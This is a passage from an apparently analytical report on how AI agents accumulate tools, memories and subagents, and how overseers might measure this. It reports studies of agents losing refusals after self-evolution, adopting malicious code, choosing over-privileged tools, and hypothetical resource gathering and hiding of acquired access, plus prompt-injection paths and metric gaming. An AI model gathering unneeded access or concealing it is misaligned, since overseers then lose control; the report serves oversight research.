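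There is little direct evidence that safety rules disappear in this way. Lin and colleagues cite the misevolution experiments, but the coding agent in them started with an empty memory, so it had no stored rules to lose. Its refusals came from the model's training, and the new strategies weakened them. The earlier memory experiments offer better support, because a continually consolidated summary lost nearly all the facts that never changed, and a standing safety rule is that kind of fact. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists as an open question how to guarantee that safety-critical records survive consolidation. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that lose track of earlier safeguards within a single long task and then take irreversible actions.

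Careless pruning is therefore also a hazard, and a shrinking store can warrant inspection as much as a growing one. Operators can guard against this by keeping safety rules outside the store, in fixed instructions or in permissions that the harness enforces. They could also ask the agent the same safety questions before and after each clean-up.

### Tools that agents make or adopt

Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent might write a tool, for example to unpack an archive file. The second task was similar but riskier, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a path designed to overwrite a system file. Averaged over eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. (The paper's introduction says over 76%, but that is the result for the worst model.) In about half of these failures the tool was faulty, and in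 the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

These figures don't show that keeping tools is worse than writing new ones. An agent that wrote fresh code for the second task might well make the same mistake. In Liu and colleagues' version of the test, the newer models failed 24 to 56% of the time. That report gives a failure rate of zero before self-evolution, but the measure counts only reuse of a stored tool, so an agent without stored tools can't fail.

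One of the hand-made cases shows a problem that does depend on reuse. An agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data, and later used it on medical records. The tool left ages and postcodes in place, which can be enough to identify a patient. It was adequate for its original job, and an inspection when the agent saved it might have found nothing wrong.

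Agents did far worse with other people's code. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, then asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of the time. An instruction to refuse unsafe projects raised its refusal rate to 69%. Among the newer models, a reminder cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance of malicious projects from 86% to 3%, but left Seed-OSS-36B's at 89%. Adopting a single malicious project is enough to do damage, so how an agent vets new tools matters more than how many it has.

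Lin and colleagues predict that dangerous tools will accumulate through what they call a capability ratchet. They argue that a useful tool survives every round of selection even if it is dangerous, and that selection almost never favours giving up an ability, but they don't measure this. In the experiments on self-written skills, agents that retired skills by rule did shrink their libraries, but the rules were based on results, so they wouldn't remove a dangerous tool that worked.

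### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Dividing a job among agents can cause harm even if each agent does its part properly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000, sending a patient home costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. Their instructions were to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

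No program can meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 patients have sepsis and the budget covers only 14 treatments (14 × $4,000 + 86 × $500 = $99,000). A program that stays within budget therefore misses at least half of the sepsis cases. The test shows which goal the agents sacrifice. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and no more than about five for the two weakest models.

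On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others lost 12 to 17 points. Operators therefore can't use tests of a single agent, or a team's results on a different task, to predict how the team will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. They had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did all three less often than the single agent. Across the models, controlling for these behaviours shrank the single agent's advantage over the team from 24 points to four. The explanation fits the news recommender less well,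 because there the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. Appointing a safety lead without the document often helped too. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety. In a third test, where teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, adding an independent ethics lead was enough to raise Opus 4.1's teams above the single agent on an ethics score.

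Srinivasan and colleagues compared ways of organising a team, not team sizes, so their experiments don't show whether ten subagents behave worse than nine. They also used only Claude models. Still, their findings suggest asking which agent is responsible for the whole result before asking how many agents there are.

Extra copies of an agent can also make a system less safe when they all attempt the same task. In the workflow experiment by Shao and colleagues, an automatic optimiser replaced a single attempt at each coding problem with three attempts and a step that picked the best. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step favoured the most detailed answer, which for malware tends to be the most harmful.

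### Clutter, or resources for later?

So far, unexplained components have been by-products of ordinary work. It would be more worrying if an agent collected them on purpose. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable AI system would tend to acquire resources whatever its goal, because money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any goal. A system that plans well will recognise this and try to get them, unless something in its goal gives it a reason not to. To an overseer, a resource collected for future use would look like a component with no clear function.

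The argument concerns systems that pursue a lasting goal. Many current agents get each task from a user and may have no aim of their own between tasks. Acquiring access also takes time and effort away from the task at hand, so a good planner wouldn't collect everything it could. But both objections weaken as operators give agents broad goals and leave them running for months.

Counting components can't distinguish clutter from resource gathering, but other evidence could. Clutter should be mostly trivial, such as duplicate notes and weather tools that came in a bundle. An agent gathering resources would favour passwords, computing power, permission to start other agents, and storage that outlasts its session. Researchers could give copies of an agent unrelated jobs and see whether they all seek the same general-purpose access, and whether they still seek it when doing so slows them down or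 lowers their score on the task. Researchers could also delete an idle tool. An agent with clutter should carry on as before, while an agent gathering resources might try to get the tool back. The strongest evidence of resource gathering would be an agent that hid what it had acquired.

Even then, a single observation might be weak evidence. Suppose one agent in 1,000 gathers resources deliberately, and those agents are 20 times as likely as others to have an unexplained administrator password. An agent with such a password would still have only about a 2% chance of gathering resources deliberately, which would be enough reason to inspect it but not to conclude that it was doing so.

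The closest tests from 2026 measure whether agents use more access than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 tasks, each with three modest tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six tools could do the job, but the modest ones sometimes failed with a temporary error. Six models used a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two. This pattern looks more like switching tools too soon to finish the task than like seeking power.

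*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. Ten models choosing from 20 overlapping skills failed 35.5 to 52.7% of the time, nearly always by picking a broader skill than the request required. In a second test, they had to pick tools for an assigned skill and failed 45 to 67% of the time. Part of the difference comes from a harder test and a stricter standard. The benchmark made broad options more convenient by having them require fewer details, and the second test counted any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as excessive.

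Telling agents how much power each tool has may make them less likely to choose tools with more power than they need. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that such labels worked more consistently when combined with an instruction to use the least powerful tool. It recommends using the labels alongside outside enforcement rather than instead of it.

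The three studies show that agents are often careless with access they already have, which makes every surplus permission more dangerous. Because the researchers supplied the tools in all three, the results don't show whether an agent would acquire access it has no current use for.

### Does any of this reach catastrophic harm?

Accumulation did not make agents behave worse in these tests. The agents did leak records, give away refunds, expose planted passwords and build programs that missed sepsis, all in simulations. The sepsis programs could kill people in a real hospital, but any of these failures would need a chain of further failures to cause a catastrophe.

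The coding agent's lost refusals come closest, because refusing is one of the barriers to serious misuse. But the requests were for ordinary kinds of malware, and the agent fulfilled about a fifth of them. This doesn't show whether stored strategies would also weaken a model's refusal to help with, say, a biological weapon. Filters that run outside the agent and never read its memory should be unaffected.

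These tests provide no evidence of deliberate resource gathering, which is the more direct route from accumulation to catastrophe. Testing for it would require running a capable agent for weeks, giving it real opportunities to gain access it doesn't need for its job, and recording which ones it takes.

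## Deployed systems: surveys and accident reports

Experiments can show that extra components harm an agent under conditions the researchers chose, but they can't show how many components real agents have or how often the unused ones cause trouble. Surveys of public tool servers and polls of companies give some idea of both. The clearest evidence of harm comes from official investigations of two accidents involving ordinary software rather than AI agents. Leftover code destroyed a rocket in one and cost a brokerage firm $460 million in the other.

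### The tools on offer

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* surveys MCP servers from two public registries, Smithery and Docker MCP Hub. The researchers started each server and discarded any that were empty, broken or duplicates, leaving 1,470. A program then listed each server's tools, and GPT-4.1 planned test calls for them.

Most servers had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256 and the next ten had more than 100 each. The survey's 12,643 tools averaged almost nine per server because a few servers had so many.

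At the time, OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools and advised developers to aim for fewer than 20, though it called this "just a soft suggestion". Users can exceed both numbers with ordinary servers. GitHub's server had 91 tools and Playwright, which controls a web browser, had 29, so a programmer who installed only those two would have 120 tools, six times the advised number and eight short of the limit. These figures were for 2025 models, and newer ones can probably cope with more. In *Tool-space Interference*, a talk about the survey, Easterbrook and Payne suggest that marketplaces could reject servers with too many tools. That would exclude the largest servers, but a user could still install ten small ones.

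Microsoft also found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The name "search" appeared on 32 servers. OpenAI's software kit for building agents reports an error when two tools share a name, while Claude Code adds a prefix to each name. The prefix lets the software tell the tools apart, but the model still has to choose between tools that seem to do the same thing.

The survey's title refers to tools that work well separately but make an agent less effective together. Microsoft's example is Magentic-One, a team of agents that could handle a programming task through GitHub's website, the command line or GitHub's MCP server. If one agent switches branches on the website, the command line stays on the old branch, and the team can lose track of which version of the code it is editing. The survey shows that the conditions for such mix-ups are common, but it doesn't measure how often they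 happen.

The length of tool output varied even more than the number of tools. The median tool returned 98 tokens per call, but 16 tools returned more than 128,000, enough to overflow GPT-4o's context window, and one averaged 557,766. Even a rare call to such a tool may make an agent lose its whole working context. A count of components doesn't capture this risk, because each tool adds one to the count regardless of how much it returns.

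The survey's largest gap is in servers that require a login. Many popular ones do, so Microsoft could often list their tools but not call them. The figures on output cover 1,312 tools, about a tenth of the total. GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of the 5,983 results without an error flag as errors. Poor test calls may explain some of these, but a usage log that relied on the flag would record broken tools as working.

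For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly selected 400 of 7,258 servers that run on the user's own machine and tried once to start each, without supplying credentials or making repairs. Only 195 started. Another 53 needed credentials, two were unavailable, and the other 150 failed. The working servers had a median of eight tools, about one in twenty had 46 or more, and the largest had 300. Three typical servers together would exceed the old advice of 20 tools. The median is at least twice Microsoft's, but the two samples came from different registries, so this doesn't show that servers are growing.

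Nearly 59% of the tools in Afsar's sample lacked the optional labels that show an agent whether a tool only reads data or can also destroy it. An overseer who wanted to deal with the most dangerous idle tools first would often have to identify them without these labels.

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned. But an abandoned server that nobody has installed can't harm anyone, and none of these surveys looked inside working agents. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) comes closer to measuring use by tracking downloads of 177,000 public tools, though people may have downloaded tools that their agents no longer call.

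### Tools that change after installation

An installed component can also change without anyone touching the agent. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the public registry's records of 21,643 servers, 8,900 of which had published more than one version. About 41% of those had changed "silently", meaning that the description or destination changed while every identifier stayed the same. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because any rewording of a description counts as a silent change, and 36% of the servers had reworded theirs.

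More seriously, 370 servers, or 4.2%, moved their remote address to a different host but kept their old name. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but a takeover by an attacker would look the same, and the protocol doesn't notify users of either. The records cover just under a year. If an agent were connected to 20 servers and each had a 4.2% chance of moving in that time, the chance that at least one moved would be about 58%, while the number of components would stay at 20. The registry doesn't store the definitions of individual tools, so nobody can use it to check whether those have changed.

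Silent changes may be a risk signal. Servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a serious security finding. If the servers in this comparison resemble the wider registry, roughly 17% of those with silent changes had such a finding, against 7% of the rest. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both the silent changes and the security findings.

Code size might explain part of the link, because the comparison didn't control for it. In a separate analysis, the odds of a serious finding nearly doubled each time the number of files rose by a factor of about 2.7, partly because a larger program gives the scanner more to flag. El Emam and colleagues found the same problem with complexity metrics. Kraishan also checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, and only 56% were real.

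### Polls about unknown agents

Companies can accumulate whole agents as well as tools. "Agent sprawl" is the usual name for agents that build up in a company without anyone registering, owning or retiring them. Most published figures on agent sprawl come from polls that security companies paid for.

*82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports an online poll that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran in January 2026, with 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells protection for AI agents, paid for the poll and helped write the questions. The Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) defines the 82% more carefully, as the share of organisations that had discovered in the past year at least one agent or workflow that security or IT hadn't known about.

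This result is weaker than it sounds in the headline. An agent is no longer unknown once the company discovers it, and the sales team that built it may have known about it all along. The figure also doesn't show that these agents were idle. In the same poll, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, which is more relevant to accumulation. Without such a process, old agents presumably stay until somebody happens to notice them.

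The respondents may also be unrepresentative. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, apparently the recruitment page for this poll, invited people to answer questions about "shadow agents" and offered gift cards and a pair of earphones as prizes. Someone who had just found a forgotten agent would have more reason to respond than someone who had never thought about the subject.

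Small changes in a survey question can change the answers a lot. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, with comments from an executive at the security company Illumio. In the survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

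Reported incident rates vary too. In the Token Security poll, 65% of respondents had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year. The figure was 47% in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a poll commissioned by another vendor, Zenity, and published five days earlier. Respondents may also be counting different things. In a third poll, with the company Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance said that companies' estimates of how many agents they had reflected confusion about what an "autonomous AI agent" is.

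Even if the Token Security figures are accurate, finding an unknown agent would be an unreliable warning sign of an incident. The survey found that 82% of companies had discovered an unknown agent but only 65% had an incident, so at least 17% must have discovered one without having an incident. Since 35% of companies had no incident, the false-alarm rate among them is at least 49%. An independent audit that compared incident rates with and without unknown agents in a random sample of companies would be more useful than another poll.

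### How an idle part does harm

Suppose a company builds an agent to compile a quarterly sales report, then stops needing the report. The agent's account can still read the customer database because nobody has withdrawn its permission. Raghu Nandakumara, the Illumio executive whom Zorz quotes, says such permissions remain because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do. Companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes."

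An attacker who steals the agent's password, or emails it hidden instructions, can use the agent's access to read the database. An idle agent may be a better target than a busy one because nobody is reading its output, so an attack could go unnoticed. Logs help only if they show who did what. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey for the security company Aembit, more than two thirds of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's, according to IT Pro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*.

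A later change can restart a forgotten component without any attacker, for example when somebody restores an old backup or writes a new skill that calls it. The component then runs in a system that has changed, and its assumptions may no longer be true.

The harm a forgotten component can cause depends mainly on what it is allowed to do. For example, a forgotten tool that can issue refunds is more dangerous than one that checks the weather. Withdrawing a component's permissions removes most of the danger even if its files remain, and is easier to reverse than deletion if the component turns out to be needed.

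It is less clear how often idle agents cause incidents. The 65% in the Token Security poll represents about 270 respondents, but the Cloud Security Alliance doesn't describe their incidents individually, so we can't tell whether an idle component played a part in any of them. The reports on Ariane 5 and Knight Capital are about ordinary software, but they trace each step from the leftover code to the damage.

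### Ariane 5: a routine with nothing left to do

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first launch, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a routine that served no purpose once the rocket had left the ground.

The rocket had two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one as a backup. Before launch, each unit took 45 minutes or more to align itself by working out which way was down and which way was north. On the earlier Ariane 4, the units switched to flight mode nine seconds before ignition, but engineers let the alignment routine run for 50 seconds after the switch. If somebody stopped the countdown in its last few seconds, the team could then restart it without repeating the whole alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch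 sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

The routine gave meaningful results only while the rocket was standing still, before lift-off. One result depended on horizontal speed, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. About 30 seconds into the flight, this result exceeded 32,767, the largest number its storage format could hold, and the resulting error shut down the backup unit. The active unit ran the same code and shut down about 0.05 seconds later.

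The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer used as if it were flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard to one side to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered, and the force of the air tore it apart.

A component count would have given no warning, because the software in these units was practically the same as on Ariane 4, which had flown safely. A usage log might even have reassured a reviewer, because the alignment routine ran on every flight. The reviewer would have had to ask what the routine was for on this rocket. The Board recommended switching off alignment after lift-off and, more generally, that no software function run in flight "unless it is needed". The European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), lists the switch-off among the corrections the agency would make.

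The useless routine was only one of several causes. Engineers had found seven variables that could trigger this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed these variables couldn't grow too large. The specification also required a unit to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that the cause would be a random hardware fault and the backup would still work. Nobody tested the units with a simulated Ariane 5 flight path. The Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the problem, so it could have saved the rocket even if nobody had noticed that the routine was useless.

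### Knight Capital: old code on one server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order system ran out of control for 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

The system took large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg did this too, and a counter stopped it when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the system and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was complete. This did no harm for the next seven years because nothing called Power Peg.

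In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders without end. Knight made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correct servers, but the same flag then started Power Peg on those too. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay another $12 million to settle the case.

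Counting routines could also have missed this error, because the upgrade was meant to replace one routine with another, so all eight servers could have had the same number. Comparing the servers' contents would have shown the difference, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the event.

A list of components idle for more than 30 days would have done better. Power Peg would have appeared on it in 2003 and stayed there for nine years, but a reviewer who saw the same harmless entry every month would probably have stopped paying attention. The useful times to raise an alarm were in 2005, when programmers moved a part that the unused code relied on, and in 2012, when they reused its flag. Both changes affected an idle component, and such changes are far rarer than idle components.

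In the hour and a half before the market opened that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't set up these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but it hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the trading. An automatic stop would have contained the loss, whatever the cause.

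Agents could fail in similar ways. A new skill might have the same name as an old one that a scheduled job still calls, much as Knight reused its flag. A company that runs eight copies of an agent might update only seven. Restoring a backup might bring back a skill that somebody removed for good reason. These analogies are imperfect because Power Peg could only follow its instructions, whereas a model might detect that an old skill no longer makes sense, or might find a plausible reason to use it.

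### What accident reports leave out

Investigators write reports about systems that failed. The same alignment routine flew on Ariane 4 without causing a failure, and nobody investigated those flights. Power Peg sat unused on Knight's servers for about nine years before it lost the firm any money. Most of the libraries that Java packages bring in are also unnecessary, and presumably most of the unnecessary ones never cause an accident.

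Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of systems are heading for a serious accident, that all of them contain unused code, and that 95% of the sound systems do too. The probability that a system with unused code is heading for an accident is then

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99\times 0.95} \approx 1.05\%,$$

which is hardly higher than the original 1%. Accident reports could show that every failed system contained unused code and still not make unused code a useful alarm.

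This report includes Ariane 501 and Knight Capital because leftover code played a part in both, so they can't show what share of accidents leftover code causes. The investigators' purposes also affect what they emphasise. The SEC was enforcing a rule about risk controls, so its order concentrates on the checks that Knight lacked. The order came from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

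The reports are better evidence of how bad such an accident can be. A small risk can justify some tidying if the possible loss is large enough. If a piece of unused code had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $460 million loss, the expected cost would be $46,000 a year, probably more than the cost of removing the code and testing what remains. The expected cost of a duplicate note in an agent's memory would usually be almost nothing.

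To find out how much idle components raise the risk, researchers would have to take a random sample of working systems, record the idle parts in each, and wait to see which failed. Such a study would take decades for rockets. Deployed agents far outnumber rocket launches and fail more often, so a study of agents might take only a year.

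## What oversight bodies could measure

A study of working agents would need the same records from each one, showing which components it has, what they are allowed to do, and when the agent last used them. In 2026 researchers proposed formats for much of this information and a way to extract some of it from an agent's code. An overseer could calculate several indicators from such records, but nobody seems to have checked whether any predict later incidents.

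### A bill of materials for agents

A software bill of materials lists the packages inside a program, so when somebody finds a flaw in a package, its users can look up which of their programs contain it. Similar lists exist for AI models and their training data. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) argues that none of these lists shows the most important thing about an agent, which is what it is allowed to do. For example, a list of packages might include a browser library, but it wouldn't show whether the agent can email outsiders without approval.

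Their format, published in June, adds fields for the agent's owner and purpose, each tool's source, permissions and side effects, what the memory store keeps and for how long, which accounts the agent can use, which actions need human approval, whether the agent can delegate work, and which logs exist. Operators can mark a field as unknown. They don't have to disclose their prompts, because a hash (a short code calculated from the text) is enough to show that a prompt has changed.

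The main fields record whether a log of tool calls exists but not how often the agent uses each tool, so a reviewer looking for idle components still has to read the log. Many agents may not keep a log good enough for this. Dutta and Moharir filled in their format for 13 open-source agents and scored how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident from the records each one keeps. Coding agents averaged 35 out of 100, and agents that search documents averaged 21.

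The new format covered 14 of 16 kinds of information, while three older types of bill of materials covered between 1 and 2. The comparison was almost certain to favour the new format, because every older type scored zero on 13 of the 16 kinds, such as approval rules and tool permissions. In a more useful test, the researchers made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool or switching off logging, and a program that compared the old and new versions classified all 33 correctly. But they changed the records, not the agents. If an operator adds a tool and forgets to record it, the program cannot detect the addition.

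Dutta and Moharir also calculated a risk score for each of the 13 agents. A second formula with different weights ranked the agents in a fairly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.73), but the two formulas assigned the same risk band, out of five, to only about six agents (46%). The score may help a reviewer decide which agent to inspect first, but a rule that penalised every agent in the "high" band would depend heavily on the choice of formula.

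Other formats exist, including one that Chu (2026) published in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* with a program that checks whether a record is valid. To compare operators, overseers would have to choose a single format.

### Reading the parts from the code

People make mistakes when they fill in records, so it would be safer to derive the records from the program itself. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, July 2026) describes a tool that does this for Python agents built with any of five common frameworks. The tool reads the source code without running it and builds a dependency graph. The nodes are agents, models, prompts, tools, memory stores and control rules such as approvals. The links show which parts belong to which agent, which parts can start others, and where information can flow.

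In one of the paper's examples, a research agent's only tool is web search. The agent can hand work to an operations agent, which can send email once somebody approves, and the two agents share a memory. A plain list would show a research agent with a fairly harmless tool. The graph shows a path from the web search through both agents to the email tool, so text on a malicious web page could influence what the company sends, and the approval is the only barrier. Removing the approval would remove a node from that path in the graph but leave the list of tools unchanged.

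Wang and colleagues used AgentFlow to search 5,399 real programs for paths of this kind. AgentFlow reports a path if text from a prompt can reach an agent, the agent can start a sensitive tool, and the agent's text can end up in that tool's input. It flagged 238 programs, or 4.4%. Two of the researchers checked 100 reports by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the path was real but led to something less dangerous, such as a database query that can't change anything. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found that AgentFlow had missed a risk in nine.

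AgentFlow missed some components because the program attached its tools while running. This is a serious limitation for long-running agents, which gain many of their components that way. AgentFlow also excludes finished products such as Claude Code, OpenClaw and Hermes. An overseer would have to list those agents' components by inspecting the live installation, including the tools available to the model, the skill folder, the memory store and any running subagents. For agents that a company programs itself, the company could analyze the code before every release, since the median analysis took 14 seconds.

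### Five indicators for one agent

Suppose an agent processes a company's orders. It starts with 40 components and uses 30 in a typical month. A year later it has 160 and uses 48. Let $N$ be the number of components, $U$ the number the agent used in the past 30 days, $X$ the number without an owner or a stated purpose, and $A$ and $R$ the numbers added and removed over $m$ months. For each idle component $i$, let $w_i$ be 1 if it can write to a live system and 0 if it can't. Let $p$ be the share of test tasks the agent passes.

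| Indicator | Formula | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net growth per month | $(A-R)/m$ | | 10 |
| Idle share | $(N-U)/N$ | 25% | 70% |
| Share without an owner or stated purpose | $X/N$ | 10% | 30% |
| Idle components with write access | $\sum w_i$ | 2 | 14 |
| Contribution of the idle components | $p_{\text{with}}-p_{\text{without}}$ | not tested | −3 points |

Reviewers can see from net growth that an agent has changed a lot since its last inspection, but not whether the change was good. Net growth also doesn't measure turnover. An agent that added 150 components and removed 30 has the same net growth as one that added 600 and removed 480, but the second may have few of its components left from the start of the year, in which case reviewers can learn little about it from tests run then.

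The idle share shows whether the agent's work grew along with its components. The number of components in use rose by 18 and the number of idle ones by 102, so idle components made up 85% of the net growth. That is a reason to ask what the new components are for, but as with Java packages, a high idle share isn't alarming in itself. The rise from 25% to 70% is more informative than the current level. Reviewers should leave out components added in the past 30 days, since the agent has hardly had time to use them.

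Suppose that 48 of the 160 components lack an owner or a stated purpose, and that 40 of those 48 are idle. The agent still relies on the other eight. An oversight body that measured only the share of idle components would miss these eight because they are in regular use.

The access indicator cuts the list of idle components to check from 112 to 14. A reviewer can often go further by looking at which accounts those components use. If the 14 reach live systems through five accounts, and no component in use needs three of them, the company can close those three without deleting anything or disturbing current work. A more refined indicator would set $w_i$ higher for components that could do more damage, so that the ability to delete a customer database counts for more than the ability to issue a $50 refund. But people would have to choose the weights, and Dutta and Moharir's two formulas show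 how much that choice can matter.

Contribution is the only one of the five measures that shows an effect on the agent's work. Testing components one at a time takes thousands of runs, so the company might test all 112 idle ones together, running 400 tasks with them and 400 without. If the agent passes 80% with them and 83% without, the three-point difference is within the margin of error of about five points, so the test has found no clear harm. The result could easily have been worse, since irrelevant skill descriptions made agents open fewer of the skills they needed. It also applies only to the group as a whole, and a helpful component may be offsetting a harmful one.

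In this example, the most useful output is a list of the 14 idle components with write access and the eight in use that nobody can explain. A reviewer could examine these 22 properly in a day or two, but could hardly do the same with 160.

### One tool or fifty?

All the counts depend on what is counted as one component. Suppose the company replaces 50 of the idle tools with one command-line tool, which the agent then uses every day. The agent now has 111 components, of which 62 are idle, so its idle share falls from 70% to 56%. But the new tool can probably do everything the old ones could and much more. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), makes a similar point about tools that control a whole computer, which let an agent do anything a person could do with a screen and keyboard.

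Counts by type are just as unreliable. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) describes how the same package of instructions can run either as a skill or as a subagent, so an operator could turn 20 skills into 20 subagents without adding any instructions. Counts also depend on the scanner. Wang and colleagues ran four tools on the same 100 programs and got totals of 141, 971, 2,295 and 3,615 components, because each tool looked for different things.

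Component counts depend on the scanner and the counting rule, which rules out a universal limit such as "no more than 100 components" and makes rankings of agents almost meaningless. Counts are more useful when a reviewer compares an agent with its own past, using the same scanner and counting rule. It also helps to count what the agent can access instead of its components. If an agent replaces 50 tools that could read ten databases with one command-line tool that can read and write to all ten, its permissions double from 10 to 20 while its component count falls. Nobody can list every possible action of a tool that can run any command, but a reviewer can still list the accounts, folders and networks that the sandbox lets it access.

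### What operators do when a number becomes a target

If a regulator capped the idle share at 50%, the easiest way to comply would be to run a script that calls every idle tool once a month. The invented agent's idle share would drop to zero. But the script would make 14 unnecessary calls to tools that can change live systems, so the cap would make the company less safe. An operator could also merge components, delete them before the inspection and reinstall them afterwards, or name "the platform team" as the owner of everything.

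Reviewers can make this harder by counting a call as use only if it belongs to a task that a person or a scheduled business process requested. They could also pick a few components at random and ask each one's owner what it does and when it last did real work. If 30% of the named owners know nothing about their component, a sample of ten will include at least one of them 97% of the time ($1-0.7^{10}$). It would be better still if a high number triggered only an inspection, because operators would then have less reason to hide clutter.

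An overseer could also measure the company's own reviewers. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes and how long they take to decide. Someone who approves every request within a few seconds probably isn't reading them. Reviewers could game these measures too, for instance by rejecting one harmless request a day, but that takes more effort than relabelling a file.

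### Tools that should be idle

An emergency tool, such as one for restoring a database, ought to sit unused. Oversight bodies could exempt such tools from the idle share, but operators could then call anything they want to keep an emergency tool. To qualify, a tool should have an owner, a written reason and the date of a recent drill. The drill also checks that the tool still works.

The exemption would lower the idle share only slightly. If 12 of the invented agent's 112 idle components were genuine emergency tools, leaving them out would lower the share from 70% to 68%. They might matter more for the access indicator, since emergency tools often need powerful permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend "just-in-time credentials" for high-impact actions, which give a component access only when it needs it. An attacker who took over an idle restore tool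 would then gain very little. But the system that issues the credentials has to keep working during the emergency, so the drill should test that too.

### Subagents that come and go

An inventory taken once a day will miss almost everything short-lived. If an agent starts 300 subagents a day and each runs for five minutes, about one is running at any given moment ($300 \times 5/1440 \approx 1$), so the inventory would list about one of the 300.

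The harness should log when each subagent starts and stops, which agent started it, and what tools and access it received. Overseers can then track the number of subagents started per day and the longest chain of delegation. The harness has to keep this log because an agent's own account of what it delegated may be incomplete.

Records may not show which agent took an action. A subagent that uses its parent's account looks like the parent to every other system. IMDA notes that current identity systems don't handle agents starting their own subagents well. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and denying access to any agent missing from a trusted registry. An unregistered subagent would then leave a trace when a system denied it access, unless it could use its parent's key. For now, the number of subagents is probably the least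 reliable count in an inventory.

### What official guidance recommends

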